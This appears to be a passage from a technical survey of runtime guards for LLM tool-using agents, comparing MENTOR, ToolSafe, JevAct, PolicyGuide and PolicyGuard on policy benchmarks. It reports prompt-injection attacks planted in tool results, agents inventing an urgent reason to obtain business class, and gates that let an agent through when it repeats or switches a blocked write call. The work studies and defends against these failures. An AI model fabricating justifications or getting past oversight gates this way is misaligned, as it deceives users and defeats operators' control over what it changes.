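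The same guardrail can protect different agents because it needs only their observations and proposed actions. But the guardrail is a trained model, so its predictions aren't guaranteed to be right, and neither were those of Oh and colleagues' learned filter when it had no separate check. The replacement isn't always binding either. In the third simulation it was still advice, and the driver's response determined what the car did.

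The driving tests were also close to classical shielding, since the agent chose between steering left, steering right and going straight. Training requires a number for how close each outcome is to failure. A bank balance or the distance to an obstacle can serve as that number, but it is much less clear what would measure how close an email comes to giving Mike information he isn't entitled to know.

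## Blocking a call and advising the next one

A guard that only blocks calls leaves the agent to find an acceptable one by itself. In one airline task that Anand and colleagues describe, a guard model called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, each time on the grounds that the user hadn't confirmed the action. The agent had no way around this and kept repeating the same three lookups. The reason was also wrong, since the manual requires confirmation only for certain actions. Anand and colleagues built MENTOR to prevent such stalls. It blocks calls that would break the rules and each time suggests a specific call the agent could make instead.

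### From a manual to a game

The example is the travel manual that most of the earlier temporal formulas came from. It requires a distance check before any booking, bans flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

MENTOR applies each formula, including the duty to book something eventually, separately to each route from $x$ to $y$. For example, the rule about distance checks becomes

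$$\neg(\text{train}_{xy} \vee \text{flight}_{xy})\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{checked}_{xy}.$$

Without the subscripts, a distance check for Toronto to Chicago would allow a booking for Toronto to Montreal, and one short route would result in a ban on flights for every route.

One language model, the translator, writes the formulas once per manual, and two others help check them. The evaluator generates short sequences of tool calls and uses the manual to label each sequence as compliant or not. A program applies the formulas to the same sequences and reports every disagreement with the labels. The translator can then revise the formulas or cite the manual to dispute a label, and a third model settles any remaining disputes. The loop ends when the formulas match the labels or after a fixed number of rounds. A match is some evidence that the translation is right, but the translator and evaluator could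 have misinterpreted the same sentence in the manual.

Software then turns the formulas into a game in which the agent picks a tool and the environment determines the result. Each game state records which requirements are still unmet. For each state, a strategy template marks which tools are unsafe and which are "progressing", meaning that they bring an unmet requirement closer to being met.

| Situation on the route | Unsafe | Makes progress |
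|---|---|---|
| No distance check yet | Any booking, ending the run | Distance check |
| Distance under 500 km | Flight booking, ending the run | Train booking |
| Distance 500 km or more | Ending the run | Either booking |
| Booking confirmed | Flight booking, if the route is short | Ending the run |

This restores some of the lookahead that most guards for LLM agents lack. The game is small because it needs only the possible kinds of result, such as "short" or "long", not a model of the world that produces them.

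### Checking the arguments

The game covers tools but not their arguments, since a name or a reason can be any string. MENTOR checks arguments with Z3, a constraint solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of conditions on text and numbers can all hold and finds values that satisfy them. The business-class rule becomes

$$\text{class} = \text{business} \;\to\; \text{allowed}(h,x,y),$$

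where $\text{allowed}(h,x,y)$ is true if the history $h$ establishes both an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats. If it is false, the solver keeps the route fixed, looks for another class and finds economy. Z3 examines only the proposed call, so the argument check doesn't look ahead as the game does.

Checking only which tools an agent calls can miss errors in the arguments, as another benchmark, SOP-Bench, shows. In its patient-intake tasks, an agent looks up facts such as a patient's insurance status and passes them to a registration tool. The benchmark's scorer doesn't check the arguments. Among the runs it counted as successful for the small model Qwen3, 68% registered a patient with details that didn't match the lookups, compared with none with MENTOR's text-based shield.

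The game and the solver both need structured facts, but the user's request and many tool results are prose, so a separate language model, the labeler, converts them. It rewrites the request as an imaginary tool call with fields for origin, destination, class and urgency. For a tool result, it picks one label from a short list, so a result of 700 km becomes "500 km or more". Fixed code then decides whether the next call complies.

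### One trip, five calls

Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

| Step | The agent's proposal | Outcome | What MENTOR adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Blocked | Check the distance first |
| 2 | Book a flight | Blocked | Check the distance first |
| 3 | Check the distance | Runs and returns 700 km | A reminder that the trip still needs a booking |
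| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Blocked | The same call in economy |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Runs and succeeds | Nothing, since no duty is open |

The reply to the first call identifies the blocked booking, quotes the rule about checking the distance, and ends with the exact call to make, with both cities filled in. In a similar task, the booking tool itself rejected business class with a message that an urgent need was required, and agents without a shield often made one up. MENTOR suggests economy instead, which doesn't prompt the agent to invent a reason. In the one run where an agent invented a reason anyway, the shield blocked the call because the user's request contained no such reason.

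### Text the agent can ignore, and probabilities it can't

The prompt shield delivers its suggestions as text, which the agent can ignore. Llama 3.1, an older model with 8 billion parameters, ignored one in a task about a patient with low magnesium. The agent was supposed to check the food inventory before giving the patient anything. It tried to give milk first, and the shield blocked the call and suggested the inventory check. The agent then listened to the patient, tried to talk to the head doctor and proposed the milk again. It never checked the inventory, and the patient went untreated.

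The token shield adds control over the writing itself. While the model is writing a tool call, MENTOR changes the probability $p(\tau)$ of each possible next token $\tau$ to

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \tau \text{ can lead only to unsafe calls} \\ p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ continues a progressing call} \\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

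The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the agent makes a different call. The experiments use $\eta = 0.5$. If the model gives a progressing token a probability near zero and MENTOR boosts no other token, MENTOR raises that probability to $0.5/1.5$, or 33%. After two skipped steps, it is $1.5/2.5$, or 60%. The shield from *Follow the STARs* also has a threshold that eventually removes every alternative. MENTOR's formula has no such threshold, so a boosted call becomes more likely with each skipped step but never certain.

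Tool names can share their first tokens. On a short route, the token for "book" stays available because it could begin a train booking, and the shield masks only the continuation that spells "flight". In the magnesium task, the token shield masked the call that gives food and made the inventory check more likely. Llama made the check, found cheese in stock and treated the patient.

With a token shield, MENTOR still checks the finished call before running it, as it does with the prompt shield. This check is needed because masking works on one piece of the call at a time, and pieces that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. For example, if a user has two trips and the manual allows business class on only one, both routes and "business" are acceptable separately, but one combination isn't. If the check fails, MENTOR returns the same refusal and advice as with the prompt shield.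 A token shield is therefore a prompt shield with masking added.

That extra control requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial providers rarely give in full. The token shield also has to match each model's format for writing tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that can work without full access to the probabilities. It makes a closed model rewrite the whole call until the call complies or the attempts run out, while with an open model it can regenerate a single argument. On customer-service tasks, every call that Claude Sonnet 4.5 executed under Agent-C followed the formal rules, and the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

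### Results on two benchmarks

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR mainly on *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 285 tasks in six domains that largely the same team generated from manuals. A language model reads part of a manual, invents a task and writes checks on the order and arguments of the tool calls. Separately, it writes a small model of the procedure from the same text. A constraint solver then looks for short runs that satisfy the checks but violate the procedure model, or the reverse, and each mismatch triggers a repair. In one task, the requested monitor is in stock, so a run that places a purchase order fails.

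The MENTOR experiments used four of these domains and two from AgentOrca, a benchmark by another group. Each table cell lists Pass^5, in percent, with no shield, with the prompt shield, and with the token shield.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANTRA, office operations | 0 / 21 / 38 | 28 / 64 / 55 | 62 / 70 / 66 | 55 / 77 / 57 |
| MANTRA, Sneaky Sasquatch | 7 / 9 / 42 | 44 / 77 / 37 | 56 / 65 / 58 | 42 / 79 / 65 |
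| MANTRA, retail | 5 / 18 / 30 | 16 / 26 / 40 | 39 / 39 / 18 | 18 / 25 / 25 |
| MANTRA, airline | 34 / 36 / 57 | 32 / 57 / 61 | 50 / 64 / 55 | 41 / 66 / 50 |
| AgentOrca, bank | 0 / 76 / 43 | 37 / 80 / 63 | 82 / 90 / 84 | 33 / 80 / 67 |
| AgentOrca, healthcare | 0 / 85 / 59 | 23 / 92 / 79 | 87 / 92 / 90 | 15 / 82 / 74 |

The prompt shield never lowered a score, and many of the gains are far larger than the standard errors. But in another set of runs, unshielded scores on MANTRA differed from these by up to 19 points. For instance, Gemma 4 scored 23% instead of 42% on Sneaky Sasquatch, the domain with the magnesium patient.

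A language model translated the manuals for both MANTRA and MENTOR, so the benchmark and the shield might share some misreadings. Shared misreadings are unlikely to explain the main result, given the large gains on AgentOrca.

Text advice worked better than token control for most agents. On MANTRA, the token shield beat the prompt shield in all four domains for Llama, which often didn't follow advice, but in only two of twelve cases for the other agents. On AgentOrca, the prompt shield did better every time, even with Llama. With the token shield, Qwen3.6 scored 18% on retail, lower than with no shield. One possible reason is that the boost is strong enough to push a capable model into calls there was good reason to postpone. In the airline tasks, Qwen3 proposed 14 calls per task with the token shield and 4 with the prompt shield. The token shield also ran with a sampling setting that allows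 very unlikely tokens, which may have lowered its scores.

Commercial models can use only the prompt shield. With it, GPT-5.4 mini gained between 14 and 27 points in every MANTRA domain, rising from 34% to 61% on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less, and its retail score rose only from 23% to 26%, which could easily be chance. Its average success on single retail runs rose more, from 29% to 41%, so the shield helped in some runs but not reliably enough for all five to succeed. On airline tasks, by contrast, Haiku's single-run success stayed at 67% while its Pass^5 rose from 55% to 64%.

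### How much of the gain comes from the advice

Anand and colleagues never ran MENTOR without its suggestions, which would have tested blocking alone directly. The nearest substitute is their baseline using AgentSpec, the language for hand-written runtime rules, which blocked calls but didn't suggest alternatives. They generated the AgentSpec rules with their own formalization loop, so both systems started from the same manuals and the same translation process. The table averages the Pass^5 results over the four open models.

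| MANTRA domain | No shield | AgentSpec rules from the same loop | MENTOR prompt shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 36% | 38% | 56% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 38% | 33% | 51% |
| Retail | 17% | 22% | 29% |
| Airline | 38% | 39% | 53% |

The averages across all four domains are 32%, 33% and 47%. On these tasks, blocking without advice was hardly better than no shield.

Agents may fail to find an alternative after a call is blocked. In a task like the Toronto trip, AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR beat AgentSpec by 14 to 21 points with three of the four agents, but by only 7 with Qwen3.6, the most capable. On operations tasks, Qwen3.6 did slightly better with AgentSpec (77%) than with MENTOR (70%). These results would make sense if stronger agents can work out an alternative themselves.

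Still, the 14-point gap can't be attributed to advice alone, because the two systems differ in other ways. AgentSpec searches tool results for fixed keywords and patterns, while MENTOR interprets them with a language model. MENTOR also looks ahead through its game and blocks the agent from finishing while a duty is open. A fair test would keep these features and remove only the line that names the next call.

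Blocking alone did better in other tests. In Kamath and colleagues' retail tests with the open model Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec raised the share of tasks completed within the policy from 25.5% to 37.4%, and Agent-C raised it to 53.3%. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates also raised success, although their refusals included reasons. A bare refusal seems to help more when the agent can easily find the right call after the wrong one is blocked.

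### Wrong rules and wrong labels

The quality of the translated rules depends heavily on the model that writes them. On operations tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules and on 68% when GPT-5.5 did. With rules from Claude Sonnet or the open model Qwen3.8, the figure was 34%. On retail tasks, it mattered much less which model wrote the rules.

Wrong labels can be worse than no shield. On Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 succeeded in three out of three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling. When any of five open models did it without special training, the figure fell to between 2% and 7%, far below what Qwen3 achieved with no shield, probably because the agent can't overrule a mistaken refusal. Anand and colleagues recovered most of the loss by training a 4-billion-parameter model on GPT-4.1's labels, which raised the figure to 68%.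 Labelling with GPT-4.1 costs at most 1.2 US cents per task, so there is little reason to use a poor labeller.

These failures also make AgentSpec less representative of blocking alone. Its keyword matching might have misclassified some results on Sneaky Sasquatch, which could explain part of its low score there.

MENTOR checks tool calls but not what the agent tells people, so Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks that involve conversation, and they adapted the retail and airline tasks accordingly. MENTOR's language for arguments includes a test for matching text, so a rule could refuse any email that contains Emily's ID number in digits, but it would not catch an email that spells the number out.

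### Stopping the agent or correcting it

A trained model can also supply both the verdict and the advice without formal rules. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a 7-billion-parameter guard that reads the run so far and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call results from an attack, and how unsafe the call is. If the guard flags a call, the agent receives the analysis in place of the tool's result, along with a suggestion to try something safer. Unlike MENTOR's suggestion, this one doesn't name a specific call.

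The attacks are mostly prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. In one example, a user asks the agent to update a treatment plan, and a database result contains a request to share another patient's cancer report. Without a guard, the agent shares the report and never updates the plan. When the agent gets feedback from the guard that the call is a privacy risk unrelated to the task, it returns to the plan.

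Mou and colleagues compared this with LlamaFirewall, which ends the run when it detects an attack, and used the same guard model in both. Each cell below shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of legitimate tasks completed.

| Agent and test | No guard | Stop the run | Return feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2 / 26.9 | 1.0 / 20.8 | 1.2 / 42.8 |
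| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 82.3 / 12.5 | 5.5 / 2.8 | 6.8 / 18.9 |
| GPT-4o, attack in a tool result | 80.0 / 48.0 | 5.5 / 46.6 | 6.2 / 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6 / 42.6 | 1.1 / 36.5 | 1.8 / 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, attack in the user's message | 95.3 / 18.8 | 5.8 / 4.0 | 7.3 / 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, attack in a tool result | 86.5 / 52.3 | 6.5 / 50.0 | 7.0 / 58.1 |

Stopping was safer in every row, but by at most 1.5 percentage points, while agents given feedback completed 2 to 26 points more of the legitimate tasks. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of stopping versus feedback, because LlamaFirewall also filters the agent's input with a second model.

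Correcting the agent instead of halting it reduced safety much more with ProbGuard than with ToolSafe. In ProbGuard, re-prompting left 14% of runs unsafe, compared with under 3% for halting. This is probably because ProbGuard's warning left the agent free to take any action next. ToolSafe also lets the agent try again, but it blocks the flagged call and checks every later one.

The content of the feedback also matters. When Qwen2.5-14B received a safety rating without any analysis, attacks planted in tool results succeeded 26% of the time instead of 7%, and task completion fell from 58% to 52%. The guard was the same in both cases, so the explanation must have changed what the agent tried next. Mou and colleagues also note that agents sometimes fail to use the feedback.

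### A gate that eventually gives way

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that combines code with a trained judge. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into short programs and yes-or-no questions. The programs check facts in the records, such as how long ago a customer booked. The judge, a decision model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, handles questions about the conversation, such as whether the user agreed to the change. When the gate flags a call, it discards the call and returns the reason to the agent, which can then revise. The gate can reject only two attempts before the next proposal runs unchecked, so an agent that keeps proposing the same call will eventually be able to run it.

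JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent must work through troubleshooting steps with a customer, and the gate intervenes if the agent tries to hand the customer over before every required step is done. The share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, and all eight tested agents improved. But the telecom gain disappeared when a different language model played the customer.

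The experiments include a placebo that sends every change back once, whether or not anything is wrong with it, but no version that only stops the agent. In a single run of each airline task, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50% of the time with no gate or with the placebo, 68% with only the code checks and 72% with the full gate. A larger test with three runs per task gave similar results for GPT-4.1. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, however, the rate of succeeding in all three runs rose from 32% to 42% with either the full gate or the placebo. Being asked to look again was apparently enough for that agent, and the gate's specific objections added no measurable benefit.

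The gate also lets many mistakes through. Of 260 labelled airline calls, 101 were wrong. The judge's questions caught 32 of these and flagged only 2 of the 159 correct calls. Of the 101 wrong calls, 42 failed none of the questions, because the questions came from the policy and the agent had done something the policy allowed but the customer hadn't asked for.

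## Guiding a whole procedure with advisory checks

Most of the guards described so far run only when the agent proposes a tool call. That works for a rule like "never cancel a non-refundable ticket", which the agent can break only by making a call. It works less well for technical support, where much of the policy covers what to ask the customer, and in what order, before anyone changes anything. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent can't operate the customer's phone and has to tell the customer which settings to change, so it can get the whole procedure wrong without changing any records.

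Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuide for procedures like these. A separate language model, the verifier, tracks the conversation, identifies the next step in the policy and sends it to the agent. MENTOR also suggests next steps, but it doesn't cover the agent's messages to people.

### Turning a policy into a graph

Kang and colleagues split the policies of the benchmark's three domains into individual requirements and sorted them by what a checker would need to know. A checker can test a limit of five passengers per booking from the call's arguments alone, but it has to read the conversation to check that the customer agreed to a change. Other requirements set the order of steps, such as confirming that a bill is paid before restoring a suspended line.

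| Domain | Arguments are enough | Needs the conversation or earlier lookups | Needs a particular order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 14 | 27 | 2 |
| Retail | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Telecom | 1 | 22 | 27 |

For each domain, GPT-5.4 converted the policy into a workflow graph once, in advance. A node can be a question for the customer, a lookup, a choice between branches or the authorization of a change. Each node specifies what has to be true for its step to count as done. Everything the policy requires before a change comes earlier than the node that authorizes that change. The graphs have between 104 and 158 nodes. The researchers compared them with the policies by hand but didn't edit them.

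Each time the customer writes, the verifier runs before the agent replies. It lists the customer's open requests and looks up each one's stored position in the graph. From there it moves forward, node by node, to the first step that the conversation doesn't yet satisfy. The software adds that step to the agent's context as advice. Ordinary code stores the new positions, so progress doesn't depend on the model's memory. The verifier accepts the customer's statements about their own choices, but accepts a fact such as a membership level only from a tool result.

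Suppose a customer asks for a seat on a particular flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent tries to book it immediately. The guide's first suggestion is to ask for the customer's ID, and its second is to look up the account. Later suggestions cover the flight search, payment, baggage, insurance and a summary for the customer to confirm. The guide authorizes the booking and supplies its exact arguments only after these steps.

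### A gate that works once per message

PolicyGuide also has a gate for write calls, the tool calls that change a record. It stops only the first unauthorized write after each customer message, so an agent can get through by repeating the call. After an interception, the software runs the verifier again to produce a correction. Kang and colleagues let the gate switch off so that an agent wouldn't get stuck in repeated interceptions.

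Another stress test used 13 saved points from airline conversations. The gate stopped the first unauthorized write every time. When the test harness then forced the agent to repeat the write, all 13 repeats went through, as did all 130 calls when it forced ten repeats each. Switching to a different unauthorized write after the first was stopped also got past the gate. After a new customer message, the gate again stopped the first attempt. The exception was transfers to a human agent, which the software kept blocking however often the LLM agent tried.

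The tests show what the gate permits but don't measure how often a real agent would ignore a correction. Still, the gate can't protect a record from an agent that is determined to change it or that keeps making the same mistake.

### When a check has to happen

Kang and colleagues support their design with a theorem about when a verifier has to run. Treat a conversation as a sequence of events, and let $\mathcal{L}(G)$ be the set of complete conversations that follow the workflow $G$. An unfinished conversation $\tau$ is valid if some continuation $\rho$ would turn it into one of these:

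$$P_G = \{\tau : \exists \rho,\; \tau\rho \in \mathcal{L}(G)\}.$$

A first deviation is a pair $(\tau, e)$, where $\tau$ is a valid conversation that could occur and $e$ is an agent action that makes it invalid. Let $D_G$ be the set of all first deviations. A checking schedule $S$ covers a deviation if the software consults the verifier after $\tau$ and before $e$ takes effect. Let $C_S$ be the set of deviations $S$ covers.

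The theorem assumes an ideal, binding verifier. It allows an action exactly when the conversation stays valid, and an action that it rejects never takes effect. With such a verifier, every run stays valid if and only if

$$C_S = D_G.$$

In words, the software has to consult the verifier before every possible first deviation, and doing so is enough.

This is enough because the conversation is valid when empty and stays valid after each event. Customer messages and tool results keep it valid by assumption, and an acceptable action proposed by the agent keeps it valid whether or not anyone checks. The only remaining case is a first deviation, which the schedule covers, so the verifier rejects it and it never takes effect.

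The schedule must cover every possible deviation. If it misses one, the verifier still allows the valid steps leading up to it, so the conversation can reach a point where nothing stops the agent from taking the wrong action.

A guard that runs only on write calls can miss a deviation in a chat message. Suppose a customer can't send picture messages. Under the telecom manual, the agent should check the phone's cellular service, then its mobile data, and only then the causes specific to picture messages. The agent skips these checks and tells the customer to reset the phone's network settings and restart it. The guard doesn't run, because the agent has only written a message. If the agent later proposes a write, such as adding data to the customer's plan, the guard can use the history to block it, but the customer has already reset the phone for no reason. If the agent never proposes a write,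 the guard never runs. If the software ran a verifier before every message and every call, the verifier would reject the instruction and direct the agent to check cellular service first.

The theorem therefore supports adding more checkpoints, but not replacing vetoes with advice. The proof relies on rejected actions never taking effect. If the agent can ignore a rejection, no schedule gives a guarantee, even one that checks every word.

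PolicyGuide falls short of the theorem's conditions in three ways. Most of its advice isn't binding, and its gate intercepts only once before letting the agent proceed. Its verifier is a language model that can misjudge a step. The verifier also runs mainly when the customer writes, so the agent can look something up and then give a wrong instruction in the same turn without another check. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments measure a reduction in risk, not a formal guarantee.

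Even with an ideal verifier, the theorem has two further limits. First, an agent that stops halfway through a procedure has done nothing invalid, so the theorem doesn't ensure that the customer gets any help. Second, the assumption that only the agent can make a run invalid fails in settings like the water tank. Opening the valve at 94 litres leaves a run that could still end well, but whether it does depends on the inflow.

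### Forbidden changes and permitted ones

The most informative comparison is with the same team's earlier guard, *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which checks only write calls. Its verifier reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool in question. It then allows the call or blocks it with a short explanation of what is missing. The agent can try again, but the verifier checks every new attempt and can block it again.

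GPT-5.4 was both agent and verifier in the main tests. In some tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. In the others, the agent has to complete a permitted change correctly. The table shows Pass^4 for each kind of task.

| Tasks | Number | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, all | 50 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline, refusals | 24 | 75.0% | 100% | 91.7% |
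| Airline, permitted changes | 26 | 19.2% | 19.2% | 34.6% |
| Retail, all | 114 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom, all | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Telecom, refusals | 43 | 44.2% | 48.8% | 72.1% |
| Telecom, permitted changes | 71 | 4.2% | 2.8% | 54.9% |

On telecom tasks, PolicyGuide outperformed PolicyGuard by 30 to 53 points (95% confidence interval). The theory predicts a gain there, since over half of the telecom requirements fix an order. The retail differences are about one or two points and aren't statistically significant. On airline tasks, PolicyGuide's overall lead over PolicyGuard could also be due to chance, but the two guards succeeded on different kinds of task.

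PolicyGuard handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in every run, while PolicyGuide failed once on each of two tasks. PolicyGuide reliably completed nine of the 26 permitted-change tasks, compared with five for PolicyGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as agent and verifier, PolicyGuard again did better on refusal tasks (24 against 22) and PolicyGuide on permitted-change tasks (12 against 6). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two guards had identical scores. The evidence that checking actions prevents more forbidden changes, while guidance completes more permitted ones, therefore comes from a few airline tasks and two of three model families. In the telecom tasks, PolicyGuide did better at both.

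Whether the airline trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a forbidden change does. In single runs with GPT-5.4, PolicyGuide completed 58.7% of permitted changes, compared with 44.2% for PolicyGuard. But PolicyGuide failed 2.1% of the cases that called for refusal, while PolicyGuard failed none. If both kinds of request were equally common, PolicyGuide would complete about seven more changes for each additional failed refusal. That might be acceptable for seat upgrades, but not for irreversible payments. The ratio is very rough because it is based on two failed refusals.

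PolicyGuard had a perfect refusal score, but its verifier still made mistakes. With other models, it approved two invalid calls, one to pay with a gift card whose balance was too low and one to book a flight that didn't exist. The booking system rejected both. With Gemini, the verifier also blocked a change that the customer had clearly confirmed, because the reply wasn't the single word "yes".

Formal rules avoid this kind of misjudgement for the requirements they cover. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for the same three domains in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that their program applies the rules as written. Across five Qwen models, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and guarded agents made none. The average success rate was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% when refusals gave no reason and 70.9% when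 they named the broken rule and gave a hint, which again suggests that unexplained refusals cause part of the drop in success from blocking. But a language model judge, which also checked requirements outside the formal rules, still found a policy violation in 6.5% of the runs with hints, compared with 9.7% of those without a guard.

### How far the telecom result carries

The unguarded GPT-5.4 agent in these tests succeeded on 38.4% of single telecom runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 98.9% for the same model on the same domain, also without a guard. At that success rate, guidance could improve the results very little.

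The two setups probably differ in several ways, such as how much the agent reasons before acting and how the simulated customer behaves. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another model, describes adding an instruction for the simulated customer in the retail and telecom tasks because the customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly without it. JevAct's telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. The 41-point gain over PolicyGuard is therefore good evidence that guidance helps an agent that struggles with long procedures, but it may not predict the gain for a well-configured agent.

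Harder procedures could make guidance useful again. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated new tasks with more varied sequences of tool calls. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% in most tests on a corrected version of τ²-bench, but only 28% to 61% on the new tasks. Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide only on the original benchmark. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that some of that benchmark's airline tasks have wrong reference answers, and a few such errors could change a comparison that depends on two to six tasks.

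### The graph without the verifier, and the reverse

PolicyGuide's gains could come from the graph, the second model or the combination. Kang and colleagues tested each part separately. One variant put the graph in the agent's own instructions and removed the verifier, the stored positions, the advice and the gate. The other kept the verifier and its schedule but gave it the original policy text instead of the graph. The retail and telecom tests used 40 tasks each, so the scores differ from those above.

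| Pass^4 | No guard | Graph, no verifier | Verifier, no graph | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 57.5% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 67.5% |

Neither part helped much alone, and in retail the agent did much worse with the graph in its instructions. Combining them helped most on telecom tasks that required a permitted change. The agent reliably completed one of these 19 tasks with no guard, one with either part alone, and 13 with both. With the graph, the verifier can continue from a stored position in a long diagnosis, whereas with only the policy text it has to work out its place again at every message.

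Kang and colleagues also gave the same graph to FlowAgent, an existing system that puts the procedure in the agent's instructions and uses code to reject tool calls that come out of order. FlowAgent reached 35.0% on the telecom tasks, about the same as either half of PolicyGuide alone.

None of these variants isolates the gate's effect. A version with advice and no gate would show how much the single interception contributes, and a version whose gate never switches off would show the drawbacks of making the check binding. Kang and colleagues mention persistent interception as a possible extension but didn't test it.

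### Right outcome, wrong procedure

The benchmark scores a run mainly by the final state of the database, so an agent can skip the diagnosis, guess the right repair and still pass. To catch such runs, two of the researchers separately wrote rules for the order of steps in the telecom tasks, covering identification, diagnosis before repair, consent and a final test. They then agreed on a common set and applied it to 160 runs of each system.

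| System | Successful runs | Successful runs that also followed the procedure | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 79 | 28 | 35% |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 24% |
| Graph, no verifier | 78 | 63 | 81% |
| Verifier, no graph | 104 | 68 | 65% |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 63% |

PolicyGuide produced by far the most runs that both succeeded and followed the procedure. PolicyGuard produced slightly fewer than no guard at all, as one might expect from a check that runs only on write calls. But 52 of PolicyGuide's 142 successful runs broke the procedure, so advice at every customer message falls far short of enforcement. The agent with the graph in its own instructions followed the procedure in a larger share of its successes (81%), but this figure isn't directly comparable because that agent succeeded much less often, and perhaps mostly on easier tasks.

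The 18 failed PolicyGuide runs had two causes. In ten, the verifier wrongly advised the agent to hand the customer to a human when a permitted repair was still available, and the agent complied. In the other eight, the agent told the customer that a transfer was needed but never made the transfer, and the verifier wasn't due to run again until the customer's next message. This is the kind of gap in the schedule that the theorem identifies as a risk.

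A narrower audit of successful airline runs measured the share of write calls that skipped a required lookup. It was 25.4% with no guard, 32.5% with PolicyGuard and 15.6% with PolicyGuide. However, Kang and colleagues found a slightly lower rate with PolicyGuard than without it in the original PolicyGuard tests, so it is uncertain whether PolicyGuard raises or lowers the rate.

### Customers who lie

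Tests with honest customers are easy for advisory checks, because nobody tries to talk the agent out of following the advice. Kang and colleagues also ran 20 airline tasks in which a simulated customer made false claims to obtain a forbidden change. The attacks succeeded in 20.0% of runs with no guard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. Both guards require evidence from tool results, which probably explains most of the reduction. They differed by three runs in 80, which could easily be chance. The simulated customers also weren't designed to exploit the gate by pushing the agent to repeat a call.

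An independent test was less favourable to PolicyGuard. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to retail tasks with persistent, manipulative customers and tested it with six other models. A run failed if the agent made a forbidden call or didn't reach the correct final state, so refusing a legitimate request could also count as a failure. PolicyGuard reduced the average failure rate from 39.3% to 29.9%.

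They also scored each agent on whether it both refused the attack and completed matching legitimate requests. PolicyGuard raised refusals of attacks by 8.8 points but the combined score by only 2.0, so agents must have completed fewer legitimate requests with the guard. ToolGuard, a set of coded checks that can't read the conversation, raised refusals slightly less, by 8.4 points, but raised the combined score by 8.6. Hashemi Rad and colleagues didn't test PolicyGuide, so it is unknown how well its advice would work against these customers.

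### What it costs

PolicyGuide's verifier runs seven to twelve times per conversation. Kang and colleagues report that it added an average of $0.40 to the agent's own cost per airline conversation, $0.34 per retail conversation and $0.56 per telecom conversation. Conversations took more than five times as long as without a guard, and the average telecom task went from about 45 seconds to about four minutes.

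PolicyGuard is much cheaper because it runs only when the agent proposes a write, which happens a little more than once per airline conversation. With GPT-5.4, it added about one cent and 13 seconds. A smaller verifier, GPT-5.4 mini, removed nearly all of the delay but lowered Pass^4 from 58% to 52%. The verifier's written reasoning accounts for about 70% of PolicyGuide's cost, so shorter reasoning or a smaller model could lower that cost. Kang and colleagues haven't measured how much either change would reduce accuracy.

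## Privacy guidance before the agent writes a message

PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard compare an agent's behaviour with a written policy. But people rarely write down in advance which facts an agent answering their personal messages may share with each colleague, neighbour or doctor. The agent, or the component that constrains it, has to work this out from the situation.

### Contextual privacy

Most research on this problem starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether a particular flow of information fits its setting, so no fact is private in itself. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the data subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the sender passes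 it on).

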